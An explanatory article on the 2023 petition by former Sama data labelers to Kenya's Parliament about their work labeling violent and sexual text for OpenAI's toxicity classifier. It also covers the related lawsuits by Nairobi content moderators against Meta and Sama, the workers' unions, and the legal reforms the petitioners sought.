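# The 2023 petition to Kenya's Parliament over OpenAI and Sama's data-labeling work

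## The labeling work Sama did for OpenAI, 2021 to January 2023

In July 2023 four people who had worked in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama petitioned Kenya's National Assembly. They asked it to regulate outsourced technology work and to investigate the conditions in which they and their colleagues had labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The labeling lasted from November 2021 to March 2022 and drew wide public attention in January 2023.

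Sama, which was called Samasource until 2021 (Truthout), has its headquarters in San Francisco and most of its workforce in East Africa. Its main business is data labeling, in which people mark what examples such as street photographs or paragraphs of text contain, so that a machine-learning system can learn from the marks. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores employers on labor standards, counted more than 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. The Kenyan figure has since dropped. *How fragile Kenya's AI economy really is* (Otieno, 2026) reports that Sama told 1,108 workers on 16 April 2026 that they were losing their jobs, after Facebook's owner, Meta, left a contract that paid most of their salaries.

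Sama markets itself as an "ethical AI" firm that lifts people out of poverty. When it invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023, the evaluators first gave it zero out of ten. They raised the score to five after Sama changed or promised to change 24 policies and practices, then gave it three in 2025, when they could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the promised changes. These scores don't cover the OpenAI project, which ended before Fairwork began its assessment.

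OpenAI needed the labels because GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words of internet text and picked up violent, sexist and racist language from it. Cleaning that text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades, according to Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), the TIME investigation that revealed the Sama contracts. OpenAI instead copied a method from social media companies. It would pay people to label a much smaller sample, then use the labels to train a toxicity classifier, a model that detects harmful text, to handle the rest.

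### From a labeled passage to a filter

A few months after the Sama work ended, OpenAI researchers described such a system in detail in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper does not mention Sama, so its classifier may not be the one that used Sama's labels, or not the only one. The paper is still a good guide to what the labels were for.

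Labeling starts with a list of categories. This list had five (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment), some of which were split into grades of severity. A labeler reads a passage and marks which categories and grades apply. For example, a labeler would mark "Take my parking space again and I'll punch you" as violence, at the grade for threats, but would mark "The magistrate fined a man who had threatened to punch his neighbor" as acceptable because it only reports a threat.

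The classifier began as a small GPT model that could already process ordinary language. The researchers replaced its last layer with eight outputs, one for each of the five categories and one for each of the three most serious grades. Before training on the labels, the model might give both parking passages a violence score of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct scores, according to the labels, are 1 and 0. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the first score and lower the second, and makes similar corrections for thousands of other passages. If training works, the model can score sentences that no labeler saw. For example, "Touch my bicycle and I'll slap you" might score 0.9.

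OpenAI can use that score in two ways. It can run the classifier over text it has collected for a future model and remove whatever scores above a cutoff, so the model never learns from it. It can also run the classifier on a chatbot's answer and, if the score is too high, block the answer before the user reads it. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that the Sama workers had contributed both to removing toxic material from training data and to a detection tool that OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT.

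Markov and colleagues also explain why labelers on such a project see so much harmful text. In a random sample of what OpenAI's customers sent, only 3.4 percent of passages received any harmful label, so labeling such a sample would mostly waste money. The researchers therefore used an early version of the classifier to pick out passages that looked harmful or that it could not classify with confidence, which raised the share to about 40 percent. This is efficient for the engineers, but labelers read roughly twelve times as much harmful text for the same number of passages. How OpenAI chose the passages it sent to Sama is not public, though much of the text appeared to Perrigo to come from the worst parts of the internet.

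Press accounts often confuse this work with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the better-known way people shape a chatbot. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe OpenAI's version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote model answers to users' requests, then ranked several of the language model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as a reward, so that the language model became more likely to give answers people preferred.

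In RLHF, people judge a chatbot's answers, and their judgments are used to train it how to reply. Sama's labelers instead sorted passages of text by the kind of harm in them, and their labels were used to train a separate detector. The two methods are easy to confuse because both reduce toxic output and OpenAI mentioned both when it launched ChatGPT. It credited RLHF with reducing harmful answers and said it used its Moderation API, a classifier service, to warn about or block unsafe content. Truthout's statement that Kenyan workers "trained" ChatGPT is fair as shorthand, but nothing in Perrigo's account suggests that the Sama teams ranked a chatbot's answers.

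### What TIME reported and what the companies disputed

Perrigo published the investigation on 18 January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. He drew on hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and on anonymous interviews with four Sama employees who had worked on the project. The documents are firmer evidence than the interviews, but the claims about the daily quota and counselling depend on what three or four people remembered. Sama disputed those claims most strongly.

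OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers (the petitioners later said 51) were split into three teams, one for each subject. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and CBS News later found the same figure in documents. The most junior labelers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, then about $170, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. Perrigo calculated that this came to $1.32 an hour after tax, or up to $1.44 for someone who beat every target. Senior staff who checked the others' labels could earn up to $2 an hour.

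Sama's spokesperson said workers took home between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. The spokesperson added that the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. The difference between the two rates was therefore not all profit, but by Sama's own figures, OpenAI paid between three and nine times what a worker took home.

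Accounts of the quota differ. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Mophat Okinyi, one of the petitioners, later told the Guardian that he read up to 700 a day (Rowe, *Kenya*, 2023). A labeler would have nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 a shift, about two minutes at 250, and some 46 seconds at 700. Even at 100 words each, 700 passages total 70,000 words, close to the length of a novel, so Okinyi's figure can only describe days when the texts were very short or he skimmed them. The three employees' range is demanding but believable. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for managing pay and mental health support.

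All four employees said that sessions with Sama's "wellness" counsellors were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to produce. Two said that they could attend only group sessions, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called the claim about group sessions "incorrect" and said that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. In a web statement that it has since updated, Sama (2022) says that its content moderators, who reviewed posts for social media platforms, worked at most 37.4 hours a week, with an hour and a half of breaks a day and an individual counselling session every two weeks. Both sides could be telling the truth about much of this, because Sama could have offered sessions that workers who were behind on their targets were unable to attend. But they cannot both be right about the refused requests.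 OpenAI said its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit material and let workers opt out without penalty.

### Sama's pay against the Kenyan minimum wage

Sama also defended its pay in a statement to the news site Quartz, quoted in BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers Earning Less than $2* (2023). The company said it paid Sh26,600 to Sh40,000 a month, which it called "more than double the minimum wage in Kenya".

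Kenya's government sets minimum wages by occupation and region, according to DW, and data labeling does not fit neatly into any of the usual occupations. While the OpenAI contracts ran, the monthly minimum in Nairobi was Sh13,572.90 for a general laborer and Sh20,904.90 for a receptionist, according to Mwanaspoti's *Uhuru upsets employers with 12pc salary rise* (2022). Both rose by 12 percent on 1 May 2022, after the work had ended. Kenya Law's *The Regulation of Wages (General) Order, 1982* (1982) requires an employer who does not house a monthly worker to add 15 percent for housing.

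| Nairobi minimum, to April 2022 | Shillings a month | Sh26,600 as a multiple | Sh40,000 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| General laborer | 13,572.90 | 1.96 | 2.95 |
| General laborer, with housing | 15,608.84 | 1.70 | 2.56 |
| Receptionist | 20,904.90 | 1.27 | 1.91 |
| Receptionist, with housing | 24,040.64 | 1.11 | 1.66 |

The claim of "more than double" is nearly true of Sama's lowest pay when compared with the laborer's minimum wage without housing, which is about the most favorable comparison available. Even the highest pay in Sama's range is less than double a receptionist's minimum wage. In a statement on its website, Sama makes the stronger claim that its moderators consistently earned three times the minimum wage. Three times the laborer's rate is Sh40,719, which is more than the highest figure in the company's range.

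Perrigo's comparison, by contrast, makes the junior labelers' pay look illegally low or close to it, by setting their $1.32 to $1.44 an hour beside a receptionist's minimum of $1.52. But the labelers' figure is after tax and the minimum is before tax. The $1.52 is also about double the hourly rate you get by dividing a receptionist's monthly minimum by 225 hours, the figure the wages order uses to calculate overtime. It probably comes from the separate, higher rates that the order sets for people hired by the hour. Sama's labelers were paid monthly salaries, so the monthly minimum is a better comparison. Their basic Sh21,000 was almost exactly a receptionist's minimum, not counting housing. With the explicit-content bonus, their pay came to about Sh29,600, which is within the range Sama gave to Quartz. TIME and Sama therefore roughly agreed on monthly pay but disagreed about what to compare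 it with.

### How the contract ended early

The decision to end the contracts came in February 2022, and Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March, eight months before they were due to run out. Accounts date the end of the work to either month. On 17 February Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Managers told the labelers late that month. At least one labeler was still at work in early March, asking OpenAI's researchers how to label an ambiguous piece of fiction.

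The reason the work ended is less certain. Sama's explanation to Perrigo involved a second project, a pilot begun in February to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50. It said that OpenAI sent instructions covering illegal categories only after the pilot had begun, that its East African staff raised concerns, and that it then stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would end its other work for OpenAI. It also dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI said that there had been a miscommunication, that it had never wanted images in the gravest category, and that it did not open the files once it realized what they might contain.

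Sama managers gave four employees a different explanation, blaming bad publicity. TIME had published an exposé of Sama's work for Facebook on 14 February, and Gonzalez's message went out three days later. By then at least one client, a Lufthansa subsidiary, had gotten Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website.

The timing fits both accounts, and both may be true. Executives already dealing with one scandal would have had good reason to drop a client whose next project involved illegal images. In 2023 a Sama spokesperson gave the Guardian a third explanation, that the company left "to focus on our core competency of computer vision data annotation", meaning the labeling of images and video. This explanation is weaker because Sama used much the same words in January 2023 for a different decision, and it was still taking on new work for OpenAI in February 2022.

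Most of the labelers moved to lower-paying Sama projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling the managers that the labeling "was a way to provide for our families". Because the work ended early, OpenAI did not pay the full $200,000. It said the contracts were worth about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, that covers 12,000 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work for 36 people. The project lasted roughly four months, so the teams probably started small or did not bill OpenAI for every hour.

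A year later, Sama withdrew from content moderation altogether. On 10 January 2023, eight days before Perrigo's article appeared, the company announced that it would give up all its remaining work with sensitive content, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and cut about 200 jobs in Nairobi. Its last moderation contract ended on 31 March 2023. Quartz's *OpenAI underpaid 200 Kenyans to perfect ChatGPT* confused this withdrawal with the earlier end of Sama's work for OpenAI, reporting that 200 people had worked for OpenAI and that Sama had closed its Nairobi office for good. The OpenAI teams were far smaller, and the office stayed open.

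## How Nairobi's content moderators organized and went to court

The campaign that led to the petition began among Facebook moderators. In February 2019 Facebook, now Meta, announced its first content review center in sub-Saharan Africa, with Sama as the contractor in Nairobi, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Daniel Motaung's union drive and lawsuit

Daniel Motaung came from South Africa that year to take one of the jobs. His lawyers say Sama's advertisements used titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants that they would see disturbing material. He led more than 100 fellow moderators in an attempt to organize, and Sama fired him, according to a TIME article excerpted by MediaWell. Sama says he bullied and coerced colleagues and that his actions put its relationship with Meta at "great risk", according to the Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit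 (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. The claim about Meta doesn't help Sama much, since almost any effective union drive at a contractor would worry the client.

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court on 10 May 2022, three months after TIME published his story. He accused them of forced labor, union busting, irregular pay and poor mental health support. He also accused them of human trafficking, alleging that Sama had used misleading advertisements to bring workers from other countries. He asked for compensation for current and former Sama workers, the same pay scale and health care for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own employees, protection of union rights, and an independent human rights audit of the Nairobi office. Motaung was the only worker giving evidence, because Sama had made the others sign non-disclosure agreements,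 according to JURIST's *Meta sued in Kenya over poor working conditions*.

Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a company not registered in Kenya, and that it had never employed Motaung. It would use both arguments again in the moderators' later case. Motaung's lawyers answered that Sama was acting as Meta's agent, because moderators worked inside Facebook's systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movements.

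On 6 February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to drop Meta from the case. Nothias, a scholar at New York University who reviewed the Kenyan lawsuits in 2026, writes that one argument that helped persuade Gakeri was that Meta offers its products to Kenyans for profit and earns advertising revenue from their use. The ruling let Motaung make his claims against Meta in a Kenyan court, though he still had to prove them. In January 2024, Gakeri also allowed him to serve court papers on Meta in the United States and Ireland.

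### The dismissals of 2023

When Sama announced in January 2023 that it was leaving content moderation, its Facebook moderators, 260 by their own count, learned that they would lose their jobs. In March a group of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the Luxembourg outsourcing company that was taking over the work. The suit began with 43 plaintiffs and grew, so the number in press reports ranges from 183 to 187, with Reuters giving 184.

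Both sides' sworn statements appear in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), the ruling on the moderators' request for emergency orders. The moderators argued that their redundancy was unlawful. They said Sama had given no genuine reason for it, had not consulted them, and would pay what it owed them only if they signed agreements not to criticize it. They believed the companies were punishing them for Motaung's lawsuit, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Majorel dismissed this as "rumours, unverifiable documents", and said it alone decided whom to recruit.

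Sama replied that it had held four consultation meetings and that it could not have selected people unfairly because it had abolished every moderator's position. Meta said it had no role in the redundancies and could not extend contracts it had not signed.

Kenyan law treats a job as redundant only if the employee's services have become superfluous, so it mattered whether the work still existed. Moderators said managers had told them that Meta refused to renew the contract. Sama denied this and said it had chosen to leave. But Sama also told the court that it had moved the last working day from 28 February to 31 March at Meta's request, to give the new contractor time to finish setting up. This is good evidence that Meta still needed the moderation done, even if Sama no longer wanted to do it.

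The two sides also described the job very differently:

| | Moderators' statements | Sama's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the job was | Some found out only during training in Nairobi | The offer letter said "Content Moderator", and recruits saw samples and could leave |
| Speed | 60 seconds or less per item on average, and 500 to 1,000 items a day | No pressure to finish in 60 seconds, and 1,000 items a day was impossible |
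| Counselling | Counsellors who listened but could not treat trauma | Accredited counsellors at any time, and a scheduled session every two weeks |
| Health insurance | Barely enough for mental health treatment | Sh1 million for inpatient and Sh50,000 for outpatient care |

Sama's objection about speed is weaker than it looks. It calculated that 1,000 items at 60 seconds each would take more than 16 hours, but the moderator who gave these figures also said she had to watch only the first and last 15 seconds of a video. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 items take eight hours and 20 minutes, as do 500 items at 60 seconds each. Her figures therefore fit a normal shift, though with no time for breaks. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) cites another moderator who gave a similar limit of 60 to 70 seconds.

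Sama denied that the work had caused any illness and said moderators could blur images, mute videos or view them in black and white. The moderators later submitted a statement from Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who examined 140 of them about a year after they stopped work. Many still showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. Kanyanya examined only people who were suing, so his findings don't show how common these conditions were among all of Sama's moderators.

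Sources disagree on how much money the moderators want. Hellerstein gives $1.6 billion, while a caption in Nation's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gives Sh25.9 billion (roughly $200 million). Nothias links the 1.6 billion figure to a different lawsuit, in which two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan rights group accuse Facebook of spreading hate speech during Ethiopia's civil war. Some reporters may have mixed up the two cases.

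### Three years of rulings

The court suspended the dismissals in March 2023 and ruled in April that it had jurisdiction. On 2 June, Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and that Sama was its agent. Sama had argued that its American parent company held the contract with Meta and had passed the work on to the Kenyan company, which therefore had no direct legal relationship with Meta. Ongaya rejected this argument, reasoning that Meta owned the work and that the work was still available.

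He ordered the companies to keep the moderators' contracts running until the case was decided, to replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical and psychiatric care, and to sort out foreign workers' immigration papers. He also told several other parties to the case to review how Kenyan law protected digital workers. A month later, the petitioners asked Parliament to take up much the same subject.

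To get these interim orders, the moderators had to show that they would probably win and that money alone could not make up for the harm of waiting. They did not have to prove their case, so Ongaya's finding about Meta is a strong early sign in their favor but not a final judgment. Kenya Law notes that another court later reviewed his ruling.

The orders were also hard to enforce. In August 2023 the two sides entered settlement talks, with Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, as the planned mediator. The talks collapsed in October. The British group Foxglove, which supports the moderators, accused Meta and Sama of making "very little attempt to address core issues", as Obulutsa (2023) reported in *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators*. Meta declined to comment. Sama said it was disappointed, was complying with all court orders, and had settled separately with about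 60 moderators.

The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt because dozens of them had not received their court-ordered wages. Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi refused on 7 December. He said the companies "did various things which they thought were lawful", according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

Meta had appealed the jurisdiction rulings in both cases. The Court of Appeal rejected both appeals on 20 September 2024, MyJoyOnline reported. Meta and Sama then planned to go to the Supreme Court and asked Nduma to pause the moderators' case until then. He declined, saying the court's only course was "to hear and determine the petition pending before it".

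Even so, neither case came to trial quickly. Nduma was due to rule in both on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed the rulings without giving a new date. Naftali Wambalo, one of the moderators, called the delay "a profound failure of the judicial promise" (Capital FM, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners*, 2026).

In April the court, which had already joined the two cases, refused Sama's request to throw out an amended version of Motaung's claims. It also summoned Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, for cross-examination, along with witnesses for Sama and for Kenya's workplace safety authorities, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). O'Hanlon had sworn that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. If her evidence holds up, it will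 weaken the argument that Meta was the real employer. The court had not set a hearing date almost four years after Motaung sued.

That argument has mattered more since November 2026, when Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was selling off its assets. If Sama cannot pay a judgment, the moderators will need Meta to be liable.

Two outside allies have done most of the work on this litigation. Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan lawyer who was then with the Nairobi firm Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, argued that a company can do business in Kenya without an office there, and the courts have so far agreed that they can hear the claims. She has also accused the companies of using the mediation to stall. Foxglove has supported Motaung and the later group, and has publicized their cases abroad. Its director, Martha Dark, told Reuters after the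 contempt ruling that the June 2023 decision was still the most important, because Meta could "no longer hide behind outsourcers". OpenAI is not a defendant in either case, so a judgment against Meta would not settle what OpenAI owes its former labelers.

### The union of 1 May 2023

On 1 May 2023, Labour Day, more than 150 current and former workers for contractors of Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi. They decided to form the African Content Moderators Union, which Hellerstein described as the first of its kind on the continent. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them.

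Richard Mathenge, one of the four petitioners, co-founded the union. He had worked at Sama for two years as a data labeler and team leader, and began organizing there with colleagues. In his 2024 documentary, *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge presents conditions at Sama as the reason for forming the union. Mophat Okinyi, another petitioner, appears in the film. Mathenge's written introduction does not mention the other two petitioners, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, and their part in the union is unclear.

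The ChatGPT labelers had never moderated a platform, but many had worked for the same company as the Facebook moderators. Both groups complained about low pay and unhelpful counselling. Mathenge wanted an umbrella organization for moderators and other technology workers across Africa, which could include both groups.

It is not known whether the Kenyan government ever registered the union. A Kenyan union needs registration before it can require an employer to recognize it and bargain. The Centre says that the workers "formed" a union in May 2023, while Hellerstein, writing five months later, says only that they had announced a drive to create one. Mathenge calls himself a current member, so the group did exist in some form, but none of these accounts mentions a registration or an agreement with an employer. Outsourced workers may have another route, because a Kenyan court ruled in a separate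 case that they can join trade unions and benefit from workplace collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

### Newer groups and the 2026 lawsuit

Mathenge also co-founded Techworkers Community Africa. Another organization, the Data Labelers Association, speaks for people who do the kind of work Sama did for OpenAI. It wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up members.

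Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to label pornographic video for eight hours a day, then work a second job posing as an AI companion in chats with lonely strangers. An algorithm assigned his personas. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that data labelers often earn just a few dollars a day and have little access to mental health care, and that software largely manages their work. These descriptions come mainly from organizers and people Koebler met in Nairobi, so they don't show what is typical, but they do suggest that the complaints of 2021 and 2022 were not limited to one contract.

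In August, Muthoni (2026) reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* on a new lawsuit that contains some of the most specific claims about recent conditions. Much of the work was data labeling, although the headline refers to moderators. The 30 former workers say they classified and transcribed images, audio and video for Meta, including footage from its Ray-Ban smart glasses, to train AI. One of them, whom the court papers call MAE, says that on his first day he saw only sexual material, which was not in his job description, and that when he protested, Sama gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign. Sama made him redundant on 30 April 2026, after details of the glasses project had leaked. He believes the company wanted to stop the workers from pursuing their complaints.

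The workers also filed documents about their hours. One schedule listed a seven-hour day with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for "well-being". By 14 January 2026, the working day was eight hours and 26 minutes, with the break cut to 30 minutes. In March, a Sama manager told staff not to comment to journalists about the company or its clients. Another manager had said the work for Meta required confidentiality.

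The group wants the court to cancel the non-disclosure agreement and award Sh3.6 billion (about $28 million), or Sh100 million each. Those figures don't match, since 30 people at Sh100 million each would get Sh3 billion. Meta and Sama denied the older group's claims about mental health care, but Muthoni reports no response from them to the new suit.

In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a group that campaigns for accountability in African technology, called for compensation for data workers and investigations of the companies involved. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the group also wants tighter rules for business process outsourcing, in which one company hires another to do its routine work. The four petitioners had asked Parliament for much the same measures in July 2023.

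## The July 2023 petition and the companies' replies

Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya filed their petition on Tuesday 11 July 2023, ten weeks after the union vote. The date comes from *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast episode released that day with interviews of Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya. Foxglove backed the petition, and Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer for the moderators suing Meta, announced it on Twitter, according to Truthout, which gives her surname as Sumbi.

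The four signed on behalf of the whole labeling team. Kairu had labeled violent text, Okinyi had checked other people's labels on the sexual content team, and Mathenge and Mulinya had led teams.

Several news outlets quoted long passages of the petition, and the quotations match closely where they overlap. The four petitioners had not sued either company, as Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* pointed out, but some coverage mistook the petition for a court case. Musau (2023), in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, calls the text "court documents", and Privacy International titled its piece *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*.

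### What the petitioners alleged

The petitioners wrote that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job". Their interviews suggest that the contracts could have become outdated when the work changed. Mulinya answered a LinkedIn advertisement for a team leader, and his team began by marking cars, trees and traffic signs in pictures of streets. Mathenge also started on data for self-driving cars, according to TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. In November 2021 Mulinya's team switched to OpenAI's text, at first without knowing who the client was.

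Kenya Law's *Employment Act* (2007) requires a written contract to include a job description. If the job changes, the employer must consult the employee, revise the contract and give written notice within a month. If Sama moved people from labeling street images to labeling violent and sexual text without taking these steps, it broke an existing law, and the petitioners needed enforcement more than new legislation.

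Nobody disputes that the labelers read descriptions of extreme violence and sexual abuse, including the abuse of children. According to the Wall Street Journal, people had written some of the passages and AI systems had generated the rest, and OpenAI's researchers reviewed them before sending them to Sama. OpenAI therefore knew what the labelers would be reading, whatever it knew about how Sama treated them. The first passages were no more than two sentences long, but later ones ran to five or six paragraphs, so Okinyi's figure of 700 passages a day is more believable for the early weeks than for the later ones.

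The petitioners also said they never received psychosocial support during the project. This is an overstatement, because two of them described counselling sessions in interviews. Okinyi said the sessions lasted 30 minutes to an hour and consisted of basic questions, such as how his day had been. Mathenge told TheWrap that a counsellor had come "at some point" but was "not qualified". Their complaint in the interviews, that the counselling was too rare and too poor to help, is more believable than the petition's claim and matches what four anonymous employees told Perrigo six months earlier.

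The petitioners wrote that the work had caused them severe mental illnesses, including post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety, paranoia and insomnia. Kairu told The Wall Street Journal that he had nightmares and became afraid of people. Mathenge said he could tell from his team's behavior that they were not doing well. Clinical psychologist Caroline Gichie told Wangari (2024), in *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, that seeing distressing content for many days on end can cause PTSD, but that whether a full disorder develops depends partly on how a person copes. The petitioners' claim is therefore plausible, but press accounts of the petition mention no medical reports, whereas the Facebook moderators later gave the court a psychiatrist's examinations of 140 people.

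The last allegation, and the one that fits the other evidence worst, was that OpenAI's contract with Sama ended abruptly and that Sama sent the workers home although they were already severely ill. Nairobi News reports a further claim that they left without all the money they were owed. But according to The Wall Street Journal, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya moved to other projects at Sama and left the company only at the end of 2022. The allegation that workers were sent home may be true of the labelers who did lose their jobs, for whom the four petitioners were also speaking, but it is misleading about at least three of the people who signed the petition.

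Any worker Sama did dismiss in March 2022 had little protection. An employer who makes someone redundant must give a month's notice or a month's pay, plus severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. Kairu joined Sama in May 2021, so a colleague hired at the same time would have had less than a year's service and no right to severance. If a temporary contract ran out, the redundancy rules might not have applied.

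The petitioners presented all this as part of a wider pattern in which, they wrote, American technology companies use outsourcing to "export harmful and dangerous work to Kenyan youth", whom they pay poorly and dispose of at will. The experience of a few dozen people on one project cannot prove such a broad charge. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) provide some independent support in *The poverty of ethical AI*. They did fieldwork at three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda and reported "alarming accounts of low wages". They submitted their study ten days before the petitioners filed, so the petition can't have prompted it, but the study also covers only Sama.

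The petitioners did not want the work to leave Kenya. Mathenge told Wangari that bringing in investors to create jobs for young people was good, as long as conditions were decent. He had taken the Sama job during the pandemic, when finding work was "a blessing in itself", he told TheWrap. Okinyi said he was proud of having helped make ChatGPT safe, but wondered whether what he received in return had been worth it.

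### What the requests would have changed

The petitioners asked the Public Petitions Committee to investigate working conditions at Sama and at other companies in Kenya that did content moderation or AI work for Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Musau describes the request as aimed at the contractors, although Mutemi said the goal was also to find out how OpenAI had "got away with such exploitation". Because no lawsuit covered the OpenAI project, an inquiry was the most likely way to make the contracts and counselling records public, though it would not have changed any rules.

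They also wanted Parliament to examine what the Ministry of Labour had done to protect young Kenyans working for foreign technology companies. Parliament could have checked this fairly easily, because the ministry should already have had some of the paperwork. Kenya Law's *Occupational Safety and Health Act* (2007) requires whoever runs a workplace to assess its risks and send a report to the local safety officer. A safety adviser must also audit the workplace every year and send the national director a copy of the report. Members of Parliament could have asked whether Sama had filed an assessment that mentioned the OpenAI project, and whether any official had read it.

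In their harshest request, the petitioners asked Parliament to propose withdrawing the licences of companies that contribute to the exploitation of young Kenyans. Press accounts don't specify which licences they meant. The labelers worked for Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited. EPZ stands for export processing zone, a scheme in which Kenya licenses exporters and gives them tax advantages, so the petitioners may have meant that licence. By July 2023, however, Sama had stopped doing content moderation. Withdrawing its licence would mostly have put people who labeled ordinary images out of work, though the threat might have made other contractors more careful.

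#### A law on harmful technology work

The petitioners asked for a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and protect the people who do it. Kenya had no such law for data labeling, and AFP later reported that it still had none. Sama's employees had the general rights of any Kenyan employee, including a day off each week, 21 working days of paid leave a year and, after two months in the job, seven days of sick leave on full pay and seven more on half pay. Two weeks is a short time to recover from a serious mental illness. None of these rights limits how much disturbing material an employer can ask someone to read in a day.

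A new law could have set that limit. The published extracts leave the details to Parliament, which could have modeled them on the safeguards that OpenAI told Perrigo it had expected from Sama. Those expectations were private, and OpenAI has not said that it checked whether Sama met them. A statute could have made the safeguards compulsory and required an inspector to check them.

#### Outsourced workers and the Employment Act

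The petitioners also asked Parliament to amend the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers. The Act, as published by Kenya Law, defines an employer as a person or company that "has entered into a contract of service" with a worker, including the employer's agents and managers. The labelers' contracts were with Sama, so OpenAI was not their employer unless a court looked beyond the contracts, as Justice Ongaya had provisionally done for Meta's moderators in June.

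Under this definition, the Act requires an employer to pay its own employees equally for work of equal value, but it does not compare employees of two different companies. A labeler at Sama could not use this rule to ask for what OpenAI paid its own staff, even for identical work. This is an example of the petitioners' complaint that outsourced workers lack the protection full-time employees get.

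The most far-reaching amendment would have made the client a joint employer, so workers could have claimed unpaid wages from OpenAI as well as Sama. The labor minister can require an employer based outside Kenya to deposit a month's wages for all its employees as security, and the amendment might have extended that power to foreign clients. Parliament could have chosen something weaker, such as minimum terms for every outsourcing contract. That would have improved conditions, but workers would have had no one else to claim from if the contractor ran out of money.

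#### Harmful content as a workplace hazard

Finally, the petitioners wanted the workplace safety law to recognize exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. The Occupational Safety and Health Act already imposed broad duties, which didn't exclude mental health. The version in force in July 2023, published by Kenya Law, required whoever ran a workplace to ensure the "safety, health and welfare" of everyone working there, give them the information and training they needed to stay safe, and tell them about risks from new technologies.

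The Act's definitions are less helpful because they suit factories better than offices. The Act defines risk as the chance of harm from a "substance", meaning a solid, liquid, gas or vapor. It defines exposure as the amount of a "workplace agent" that reaches a worker's body or that the body absorbs. Both definitions clearly cover a toxic solvent, but it is less clear that they cover a violent paragraph. An employer could argue that it had no duty to assess the risk of reading such paragraphs, and a worker could answer that the general duty to protect health covers all kinds of harm.

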